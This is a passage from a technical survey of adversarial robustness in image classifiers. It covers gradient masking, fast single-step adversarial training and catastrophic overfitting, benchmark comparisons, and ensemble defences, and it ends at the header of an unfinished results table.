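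Many papers claimed that combining another defence with adversarial training worked better than either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone, as it had been with thermometer encoding. If the inner attack cannot find adversarial examples through the added component, the network does not learn to resist them. The paper on ME-Net, a randomised defence among the thirteen, reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was combined with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 26.3% on 1,000 test images, well below the 44.04% for PGD adversarial training.

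No single strategy broke all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. RobustBench's use of AutoAttack, which is automated, only partly conflicts with that conclusion, because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It gives a fairly tight bound on robust accuracy for deterministic networks trained on strong attacks, but a defence with a new kind of component needs an attack designed for that component.

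*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. It counts adversarial training among the few defences that still hold up, but notes that the method scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over to other threat models.

### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

The k-winners-take-all defence shows how AutoAttack can fail. It replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, outputs of (3.00, 2.99, 1.00) become (3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image makes them (2.99, 3.00, 1.00), the result is (0, 3.00, 0). The network's output therefore jumps constantly as the image changes, and the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points, as the designers intended.

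The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. FAB failed on every image that the network classified correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

AutoAttack showed that the claim was false, but its own accuracy figure was still much too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images, accuracy fell to 8.0%. A large gap between the results of Square Attack and the gradient attacks therefore suggests that AutoAttack's figure may also be too high.

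### Possible masking in methods from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train classifiers with reinforcement learning. Half the time, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities; otherwise, it picks one uniformly at random. It receives a reward if the class is correct. Training takes 2,000 epochs instead of 100. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way had 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 7, compared with 5.00% after ordinary training.

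Zou and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, and the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared. In their AutoAttack results, accuracy after Square Attack was 11.96% with reinforcement learning and 11.6% with ordinary training. Adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. They conclude that the method makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them, and they still consider this a useful layer of defence. They list as a limitation that they did not design an attack specifically for these networks.

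The results from Zou and colleagues show how badly the L2 attack failed. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 2 allows every perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 8/255, and many more, so true robust accuracy can't be higher under the L2 budget. Yet the network had 69.05% accuracy under L2 PGD with a budget of 2 and 15.76% under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, so the L2 result was at least 53 points too high. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign operation in L-infinity PGD, which discards the gradient's magnitude. That may explain why the L-infinity attack worked better, but the L2 result still overstates the network's robustness.

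A pre-trained ResNet-18 with no defence had 67.61% accuracy under the same L2 attack with a budget of 7. A failed attack is a much more likely explanation than the paper's suggestion that deeper networks learn smoother representations, because on RobustBench an ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, one fourteenth as large.

Zou and colleagues got more promising results when they combined reinforcement learning with FGSM-based adversarial training. Accuracy after Square Attack was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for the same adversarial training without reinforcement learning. Gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large in a test that includes a gradient-free attack, but only an adaptive attack could show how much of the gain is real.

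Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 to an adversarially trained network. The module learns a mask over the channels of one layer and uses it to weaken some activations more than others. They made the mask differentiable to avoid the failure of k-winners-take-all. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 for A3 and two earlier modules, CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels they identify as non-robust.

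| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so about two thirds of the gain measured with PGD disappeared under the stronger test. CAS and CIFS improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack.

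A differentiable mask can still have a nearly useless gradient. Without the random noise that the method adds, A3's mask is 1/(1 + exp(−10u)) for an input u. At u = 1 its value is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.0005, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary curve 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Running BPDA with the ordinary curve in the backward pass would be a simple test of whether the remaining three points depend on the mask.

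## Cheaper inner attacks and catastrophic overfitting, 2019–2026

PGD adversarial training held up better than rival methods in the retests, but with k attack steps it needs about k + 1 forward-backward passes for every weight update. From 2019, researchers cut this to two passes, and in one method to a single pass. Some of these faster methods perform nearly as well as PGD training. Many of the faster methods suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the single-step attack used to train it.

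### Free and fast adversarial training

Each PGD step runs a backward pass through the whole network to reach the image. The same pass could also produce the gradient for the weights, but PGD training ignores that gradient until the attack is over. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both gradients every time. For each batch, their method repeats the following m times:

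1. compute the loss at x + δ and, in one backward pass, its gradients with respect to the weights and the image;
2. update the weights;
3. move δ by ε along the sign of the image gradient and clip it to the budget.

The method divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, training that would ordinarily take 96 epochs takes 12, with eight weight updates on each batch. The drawbacks are that each perturbation is computed from weights that are one update old and that the network sees the same images m times in a row.

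Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. They started the attack from a random point:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

Each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The method takes two passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. It closely resembles R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues had tried without success as a training attack in 2017, but it makes larger changes within the same limit ε. R+FGSM moves a colour value by an average of ε/2 along the gradient's sign. With α = ε, Wong and colleagues' version moves it by an average of 0.75ε, because half the values move by the full ε and the rest by amounts spread evenly between zero and ε.

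Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed both methods on CIFAR-10. Free training took about 1,980 seconds and random-start FGSM about 1,900, compared with 6,950 for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, free training had 44.34% accuracy and PGD training had 44.33%. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.09% over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, which suggests that at least one run went wrong.

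### What happens during a collapse

Pan (2026) examined a collapse most closely, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, using the benchmark's settings. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

An epoch has about 380 batches, so Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before catastrophic overfitting and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The run would have appeared to be going well if judged only by clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack.

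A weak multi-step test would not have helped either. With three steps of 2/255, PGD put the collapsed network's robust accuracy at 86%, more than its clean accuracy just after the collapse. This is the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in single-step training in 2017. (Robust overfitting, which also affects multi-step training, is a slower and separate problem.)

The cosine similarity gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. Pan found no reliable warning in measurements taken once per epoch. Variance and autocorrelation, which often change before an abrupt transition, gave an alarm in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

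Images lost their robustness in a fairly similar order in two independently trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.48. In the first network, about 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had a smaller gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others.

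### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Random starts reduce the risk of collapse but do not remove it. Two later remedies are GradAlign, which trains the network so that a single attack step is accurate, and N-FGSM, which changes the attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) introduced GradAlign in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

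Here η is a random point in the box. The penalty is zero when the gradient points in the same direction at the image and at the random point. For an image with two values, suppose the gradient is (3, 1) at the image and (3, −1) at the random point. The cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2λ, and an attack that followed the first gradient would eventually move the second value the wrong way.

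*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives a reason why this helps. For an L2 budget, it treats the best perturbation as one that another gradient step would leave unchanged. If the gradient points in the same direction before and after the first step, the attack has already found such a perturbation, and more steps would not change it.

GradAlign's penalty contains a gradient, so training must differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights, which is slow. In the benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long as FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,575 seconds for PGD training, the method it was meant to replace.

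N-FGSM costs almost nothing extra. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Make Some Noise*. It widens the random start and drops the clipping:

δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with each entry of η uniform between −kε and kε

With k = 2 and α = ε, N-FGSM can move a colour value by as much as 3ε, or 24/255 at the usual budget. It doesn't clip the perturbation, so the average movement along the gradient's sign is a full ε. The network therefore trains on many perturbations larger than any it faces in testing. In the benchmark, N-FGSM took 1,941 seconds and reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as GradAlign's 47.99%.

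### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for fast methods were hard to compare because they came from different networks, schedules and amounts of data. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each one three times for 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and no additional or synthetic images. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a similar network for Tiny-ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 throughout.

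The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods, and training time on CIFAR-10. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods. NuAT penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) of the difference between the network's outputs on a batch of clean images and on the attacked versions. LIET is designed to remove label information from the training attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
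|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 s | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 s | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 s | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 s | 21.44% | 17.04% |
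| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. That depends on which PGD result is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 lower-compute methods beat plain PGD (free training by only 0.01 points). None beats PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET beats it by 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs.

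Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights as the final network. Here, each update adds 0.9995 times the old average to 0.0005 times the current weights. The paper states that every method received weight averaging, yet it lists PGD training with and without it, with results that differ by more than six points. If the single-step methods had averaging and the plain PGD network did not, much of their apparent advantage comes from averaging. The fairer conclusion is that the best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 while taking around 40% as long.

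Pan co-designed LIET and three other methods in the comparison, but the code and results are public, so others can check them.

### How the choice of checkpoint hides collapses

For each run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). This is a sensible way to obtain a usable network, and the selected checkpoints do reach the reported accuracies, but the table doesn't show whether training later collapsed. A method that collapses at epoch 20 gets the score of a checkpoint from before the collapse.

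Pan describes FGSM's result in the benchmark as rescued by weight averaging. The result was 37.28% with a standard deviation of only 0.30, which makes the method look weak but dependable. In the benchmark's released training curves for CIFAR-10, however, Pan found that 11 of the 63 runs had collapsed, and that in seven of those 11 the averaged weights never did.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, make the problem easy to see by reporting both the best and final checkpoints. They trained with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 12.63% at the best checkpoint and 0.00% at the final one, which had 80.80% clean accuracy.

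The rule can also select a network that has already collapsed. One of Pan's checkpoints had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Something similar probably happened to ELLE, a method in the benchmark that encourages the loss to be locally linear. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the runs had about the same accuracy, they were near 47% and the third was near 3%.

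Pan reports another collapsed run with 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images and 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test set, and thinks the network had memorised the held-out images. It is hard to see how it could have done so if they were held out. The attacks also differed in strength, so gradient masking that stops a ten-step attack but not a 50-step one could explain the gap.

### Curvature and a fixed step size

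*SORA* explains collapse by the shape of the loss around each image. If every training perturbation has the same large size, the network can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it in between. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting. It reports FGSM attacks of other sizes on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, so the loss could not have been close to linear along the attack direction.

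When FGSM steps past the peak of the loss, the attacked image can have a lower loss than the clean one. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls such images abnormal adversarial examples. They become much more common around the time of catastrophic overfitting. Training on them seems to make the loss surface more curved, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing them can prevent catastrophic overfitting.

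To detect the bending early, *SORA* compares two gradients:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x′ + δ, y) )

Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the attack's step. PertAlign compares two gradients that training already computes, one for the attack and one during the weight update, whereas GradAlign needs an additional gradient for a similar comparison. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

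The same two gradients give an estimate of the best step size. Let g be the gradient before the step and p its sign. For a step of size α along p, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(α) ≈ L(0) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). A trial step of size α₀ leads to a new gradient g′ = g + α₀Hp. Substituting this gives a formula that does not contain H:

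α* = α₀ / (1 − v), where v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁

The ratio v is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. If v is 0.5, the peak is at twice the trial step, and if v is 0, the trial step lands exactly on the peak. The method sets α₀ to 0.02, smooths v over past batches and caps α* at 2ε. It then moves each colour value by a random amount between zero and α*. The estimate comes from earlier batches, so it needs no further passes.

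On CIFAR-10, the method used the largest allowed step from early in training until the end, so adapting the step had almost no effect. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small tissue images, it kept adjusting the step. Without this adaptation, the network lost most of its accuracy under PGD, but removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%. These results support matching the step to the curvature much more than they support varying the perturbations, which *SORA* presents as central to preventing catastrophic overfitting.

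### The choice of norm

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* starts from the observation that collapse is common in training with an L-infinity budget and rare with an L2 budget. It blames gradients concentrated in a few colour values, and measures their spread with

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

If 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size and the rest have zero gradient, PR₁ is 100. An L2 attack would change only those 100 values. The more concentrated the gradient is, the larger the angle between it and the FGSM direction. With PR₁ = 100, the cosine of that angle is at most √(100/3,072), or 0.18. The proposed remedy uses a norm between L2 and L-infinity that is closer to L2 when the gradient is concentrated.

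In the comparison between norms, the effect of the norm is hard to separate from the effect of perturbation size. In the experiment that motivates the paper, the L2 budget was 32/255, or 0.125, while an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, nearly 14 times as much. The L2 run may have been stable mainly because its perturbations were so small. Intermediate norms with the same ε also allow shorter perturbations than L-infinity does.

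### A backdoor-like mechanism

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen label to any image containing it. A related technique makes a dataset "unlearnable" by adding patterns to every image, which the network learns instead of the images' content. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weaker form of this. They say that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern typical of the image's class, and that the network learns to detect it through a separate pathway.

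Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255. They first compared the perturbation signs for different classes. At epoch 5, before the collapse, each class had its own distribution, but by epoch 20 the distributions overlapped completely. They infer that a new pathway had begun to dominate the gradient. But if the perturbations contained strong class-specific triggers, one would expect the distributions to stay distinct. Zhao and colleagues accept that the triggers are only a small part of the perturbation.

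They then added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With random-start FGSM, the final network's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.00% to 14.76%. However, the formula in the paper applies the penalty to the sign of a gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty as written could not change the weights. The code presumably differs from the formula. This makes it hard to tell what prevented the collapse, so the result is not good evidence for class-specific patterns.

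Zhao and colleagues also tested a repair method used for backdoored networks. Whenever a network collapsed, they trained it on clean images for one epoch and then went back to FGSM. Training all the layers this way gave stable results in all three runs, with a final accuracy of 15.11%. They warn that the repair is temporary and that collapse tends to return.

Collapsed networks also had some unusually large weights. A more lasting remedy therefore penalises outliers in each convolutional layer:

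Σ exp( |w − w̄|/w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

Here w̄ is the mean absolute weight of the layer. The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight 5w̄ from the mean and 7.4 for one 12w̄ away, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. All three runs with random-start FGSM stayed stable and ended at 15.70%. An ordinary L2 penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights prevented it only sometimes.

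In 2023, He and colleagues gave FGSM random labels to test more directly whether the network predicts labels from the perturbation. Networks trained at 16/255 predicted those random labels far more often than networks trained at 8/255, so the backdoor comparison fits large budgets better than the usual 8/255.

### Weight drift

To study where the weights go during a collapse and why training does not bring them back, Pan compared the current weights w with their running average w̄. The average stayed robust, with 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse.

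Pan then evaluated the model along the straight line from the average weights w̄ to the current weights w, given by w̄ + α(w − w̄), recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line and was no lower at the current weights than at the average. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value, mostly beyond α = 0.6. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

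This explains the persistence of collapse better than its onset. If the weights merely wandered along a flat direction, different runs should collapse at very different times, or not at all, but all three FGSM runs collapsed within three epochs of one another. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, although the general argument assumes it has none.

The average stays robust at first because it responds slowly to sudden changes in the weights. With a decay of 0.9995, the latest 100 batches make up only 4.9% of it. If the weights jumped to a collapsed point and stayed there, the average would be 60% of the way to that point after about five epochs. In the four collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark where the average also failed, it failed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did.

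The proposed remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse. On one run, a threshold of 8 gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch too late and the run ended at 7.94%.

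Pan combined this guard with a new single-step loss that has two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, one of them taken from NuAT. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, while none collapsed with it, and the guarded runs averaged 50.45%. But the guard acted in only one of those runs, and one of the seeds that had collapsed without the guard did not collapse this time even though it was never reset, apparently by chance. Pan notes that no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

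On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the guard never triggered in the main runs, so the results (27.15% and 20.47%) are due to the new loss. They are slightly better than PGD training with weight averaging, with about half the computation. The guard did little for plain FGSM, which reached 38.34%, because its average drifts too.

### How far the explanations agree

The curvature and weight-drift accounts fit together well, since the first describes how the loss changes around an image and the second describes how the weights move to produce that change. Both report that gradient directions become less aligned before accuracy under PGD falls. Together they suggest that as the weights drift, the loss becomes more curved, FGSM's single step overshoots the maximum, and the network trains on images that are no longer difficult. The training loss stays low, so training does not correct the problem.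 The timing makes this sequence plausible but does not establish what starts it.

*SORA* may also explain why the three-step attack did so badly against Pan's collapsed network. Three steps of 2/255 move at most 6/255 from the original image, a distance at which the collapsed network in *SORA* was accurate again. If the gradients kept the same signs at every step, the attack would end at that distance.

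The backdoor account is only partly compatible with weight drift. Pan says that the training attack has no effect after a collapse, so the network in practice trains on clean images. But Zhao and colleagues found that an epoch of truly clean training could undo a collapse, which means that the perturbations were still affecting the network. The difference in perturbation budget may explain the disagreement, since He and colleagues' networks followed the perturbation much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

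The two studies also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a small number of outlying weights form the harmful pathway. Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their earlier values, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. In earlier work by He and colleagues, removing one channel destroyed a collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM. Changing a few weights seems to be enough to remove the false robustness, but not to restore real robustness.

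### Which remedies hold

The next table shows harder tests of the same remedies, all measured with AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 tests at ε = 16/255. The tests on PathMNIST and a second medical dataset, TissueMNIST, come from *SORA* and use ε = 8/255. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that method.

| Training | CIFAR-10 at 16/255, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10 at 16/255, final | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
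|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 12.63% | 0.00% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 17.02% | 0.00% | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| NuAT | 18.43% | 18.06% | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| N-FGSM | – | – | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| SORA | – | – | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD, 2 steps | – | – | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD, 10 steps | – | – | 50.70% | 48.56% |

GradAlign and the random start both fail outside the setting where they became popular. All three GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed, and its results on TissueMNIST had a standard deviation of 21.91 points. NuAT is stable at the larger budget but not across datasets, since it also did badly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Pan traced the same failure in the new loss to the weight on the nuclear-norm penalty. At a weight of 4.0, which worked well on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.2%, and reducing the weight to about 1.25 fixed the problem.

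N-FGSM works on the three benchmark datasets and on TissueMNIST, where it almost equals ten-step PGD, but it collapses on PathMNIST. Its perturbations on PathMNIST are as varied as on the other datasets, which is another reason to doubt that variety alone prevents collapse.

SORA has the best record of the single-step methods across datasets, with the same settings everywhere. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 18.56%, against 15.52% for N-FGSM and zero for plain FGSM, though SORA's figure comes from a single run. The SORA paper's PathMNIST result involved some limited tuning of SORA and the other methods, so it is less independent than the results on the remaining datasets. LIET was consistently strong in the benchmark.

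The risk of catastrophic overfitting also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer trained with plain FGSM did not collapse. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91%, close to the 22.21% from training with two-step PGD. On PathMNIST, however, the same kind of network reached 8.02% with FGSM and 43.09% with two-step PGD.

Two-step PGD needs only one more pass than FGSM. On PathMNIST, it beat every single-step method tested in *SORA* on all four convolutional networks and the transformer. With a SENet-18, where the margin was among the smallest, it had 43.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.88% for ELLE, the best single-step method. For a new dataset on which single-step methods are untested, adding a second attack step is probably a safer use of computation than searching for the right single-step method.

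## Defences built from several models, 2019–2026

The defences in this section keep several networks, called members, and combine their predictions for each image, whereas ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier. Their designers hoped that a perturbation that fooled one member would not fool the others, so that the ensemble could resist attacks without the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

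### Why averaging alone gives little

An ensemble of K members usually averages their class probabilities:

F(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Fᵏ(x)

An ensemble can also take a majority vote, which would be a strong defence if its members failed independently. If a perturbation fools each member with probability 0.3, a vote of three then fails 21.6% of the time and a vote of nine fails 9.9% of the time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of independent members, and gives similar bounds for weakly correlated ones. But voting helps only if each member resists the perturbation more than half the time. If the perturbation fools each member with probability 0.9, a vote of three fails 97.2% of the time.

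Ordinary ensembles add little robustness. Networks trained on the same data share many weaknesses, so adversarial examples transfer between them. A white-box attacker can also follow the gradient of the members' average loss to look for one perturbation that fools them all. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested ensembles of ResNet-20s (small residual networks) on CIFAR-10. At an L-infinity budget of 0.01, less than a third of the customary 8/255, an ensemble of three had 1.1% accuracy under white-box PGD and an ensemble of eight had 2.8%. At 0.03, just below the customary budget, even transfer attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

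Making the members' gradients differ also has a limited effect, at least for small perturbations. Suppose the gradients of K members have equal length and the attacker has an L2 budget. If the gradients are perpendicular, the best perturbation raises the average loss by 1/√K of what it would if they all pointed the same way. To achieve the same increase, the attacker would therefore need a perturbation about 1.7 times as large with three members and about 2.8 times as large with eight.

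### Disagreement about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained members to agree on the correct class but disagree about the others. They take each member's probabilities, leave out the correct class and rescale the rest to a vector of length 1. With these K vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the ensemble's diversity is

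ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0 when two are identical. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.19. Adaptive diversity promotion (ADP) trains all the members together to minimise

Σₖ L(Fᵏ(x), y) − α · H(F) − β · log ED

H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term cannot work alone. When α is zero, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, leaving none for the wrong classes. The entropy term keeps the correct class's probability below 1. With three members, ten classes and their setting of α = 2, their equation for the optimum gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59. Each member spreads the rest over three wrong classes that no other member uses.

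On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the accuracy of three ResNet-20s under ten-step PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at ε = 0.02. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 93.4%. Training with the entropy term alone gave 43.2% at ε = 0.01, so most of the gain did not need the diversity term, although Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3% at ε = 0.01.

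The attack in these tests was weak. Its ten steps of ε/10 can move a colour value by at most ε, half the width of the box, so a value that starts at the wrong edge gets no further than the middle. The undefended ensemble had 18.5% accuracy under the same attack without a random start, so the random start made the attack weaker.

Yang and colleagues retrained ADP and attacked it with 50 steps of size ε/5 from five random starts, which reduced its accuracy to 9.3% at ε = 0.01 and 0.4% at ε = 0.02. ADP was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks in 2020. Its loss shapes the predictions on clean images but does not prevent one perturbation from lowering the correct class's score in every member of the ensemble. Between 60% and 70% of the attacks on one member also fooled another.

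### Gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, aimed at the cause of transfer more directly. If gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image, their gradient alignment loss is

GAL = log Σ over i < j of exp( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) )

GAL is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members' gradients. Training adds 0.5 times GAL to the average cross-entropy. The usual ReLU activation stalls this training because it makes many gradient entries exactly zero. The method therefore uses leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

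Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transfer attacks. For an ensemble of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but only from 3.2% to 11.7% at ε = 0.09. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

Yang and colleagues used a harder transfer test. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image, using three source ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the defence classified all 30 correctly. An ensemble of five models trained with GAL had 33.3% accuracy at ε = 0.03, and adding more models lowered its accuracy. Under white-box PGD at the same ε, the five-model ensemble had 0.5% accuracy.

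Misaligned gradients can also make a weak ensemble look strong. If two members have gradients of equal length in opposite directions, their average gradient is zero. A gradient attack on the average loss then has no direction to follow at the clean image, although each member may still be easy to fool. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a gradient diversity rating for ensembles and reports that it correlates with robustness, but the correlation could partly reflect this kind of gradient masking.

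### DVERGE

Yang and colleagues defined diversity by the images that fool each member. Take an image x of a dog and an unrelated image x_s of a ship. For member j and one of its layers, f_jˡ, their method searches for

x′ⱼ = the z with ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε that minimises ‖f_jˡ(z) − f_jˡ(x)‖₂²

The result still looks like the ship, but its features in that layer resemble those of the dog, so member j will probably call it a dog. The other members learn to call it a ship. Member i minimises

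E [ Σ over j ≠ i of L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y_s) ]

where y_s is the correct label of x_s. The members take turns, so all of them keep changing, whereas the source networks in ensemble adversarial training stay frozen. No member trains on attacks against itself. Each can therefore keep its own weaknesses as long as the others do not share them, which is how DVERGE preserves clean accuracy.

The search runs ten steps of PGD with momentum and needs a large perturbation budget. A three-member ensemble trained at ε = 0.03 had 4.2% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 53.2% when trained at ε = 0.07. Only 3–6% of successful attacks transferred between members of the three-member ensemble. The table gives Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for each method, averaged over three runs.

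| Training | Members | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
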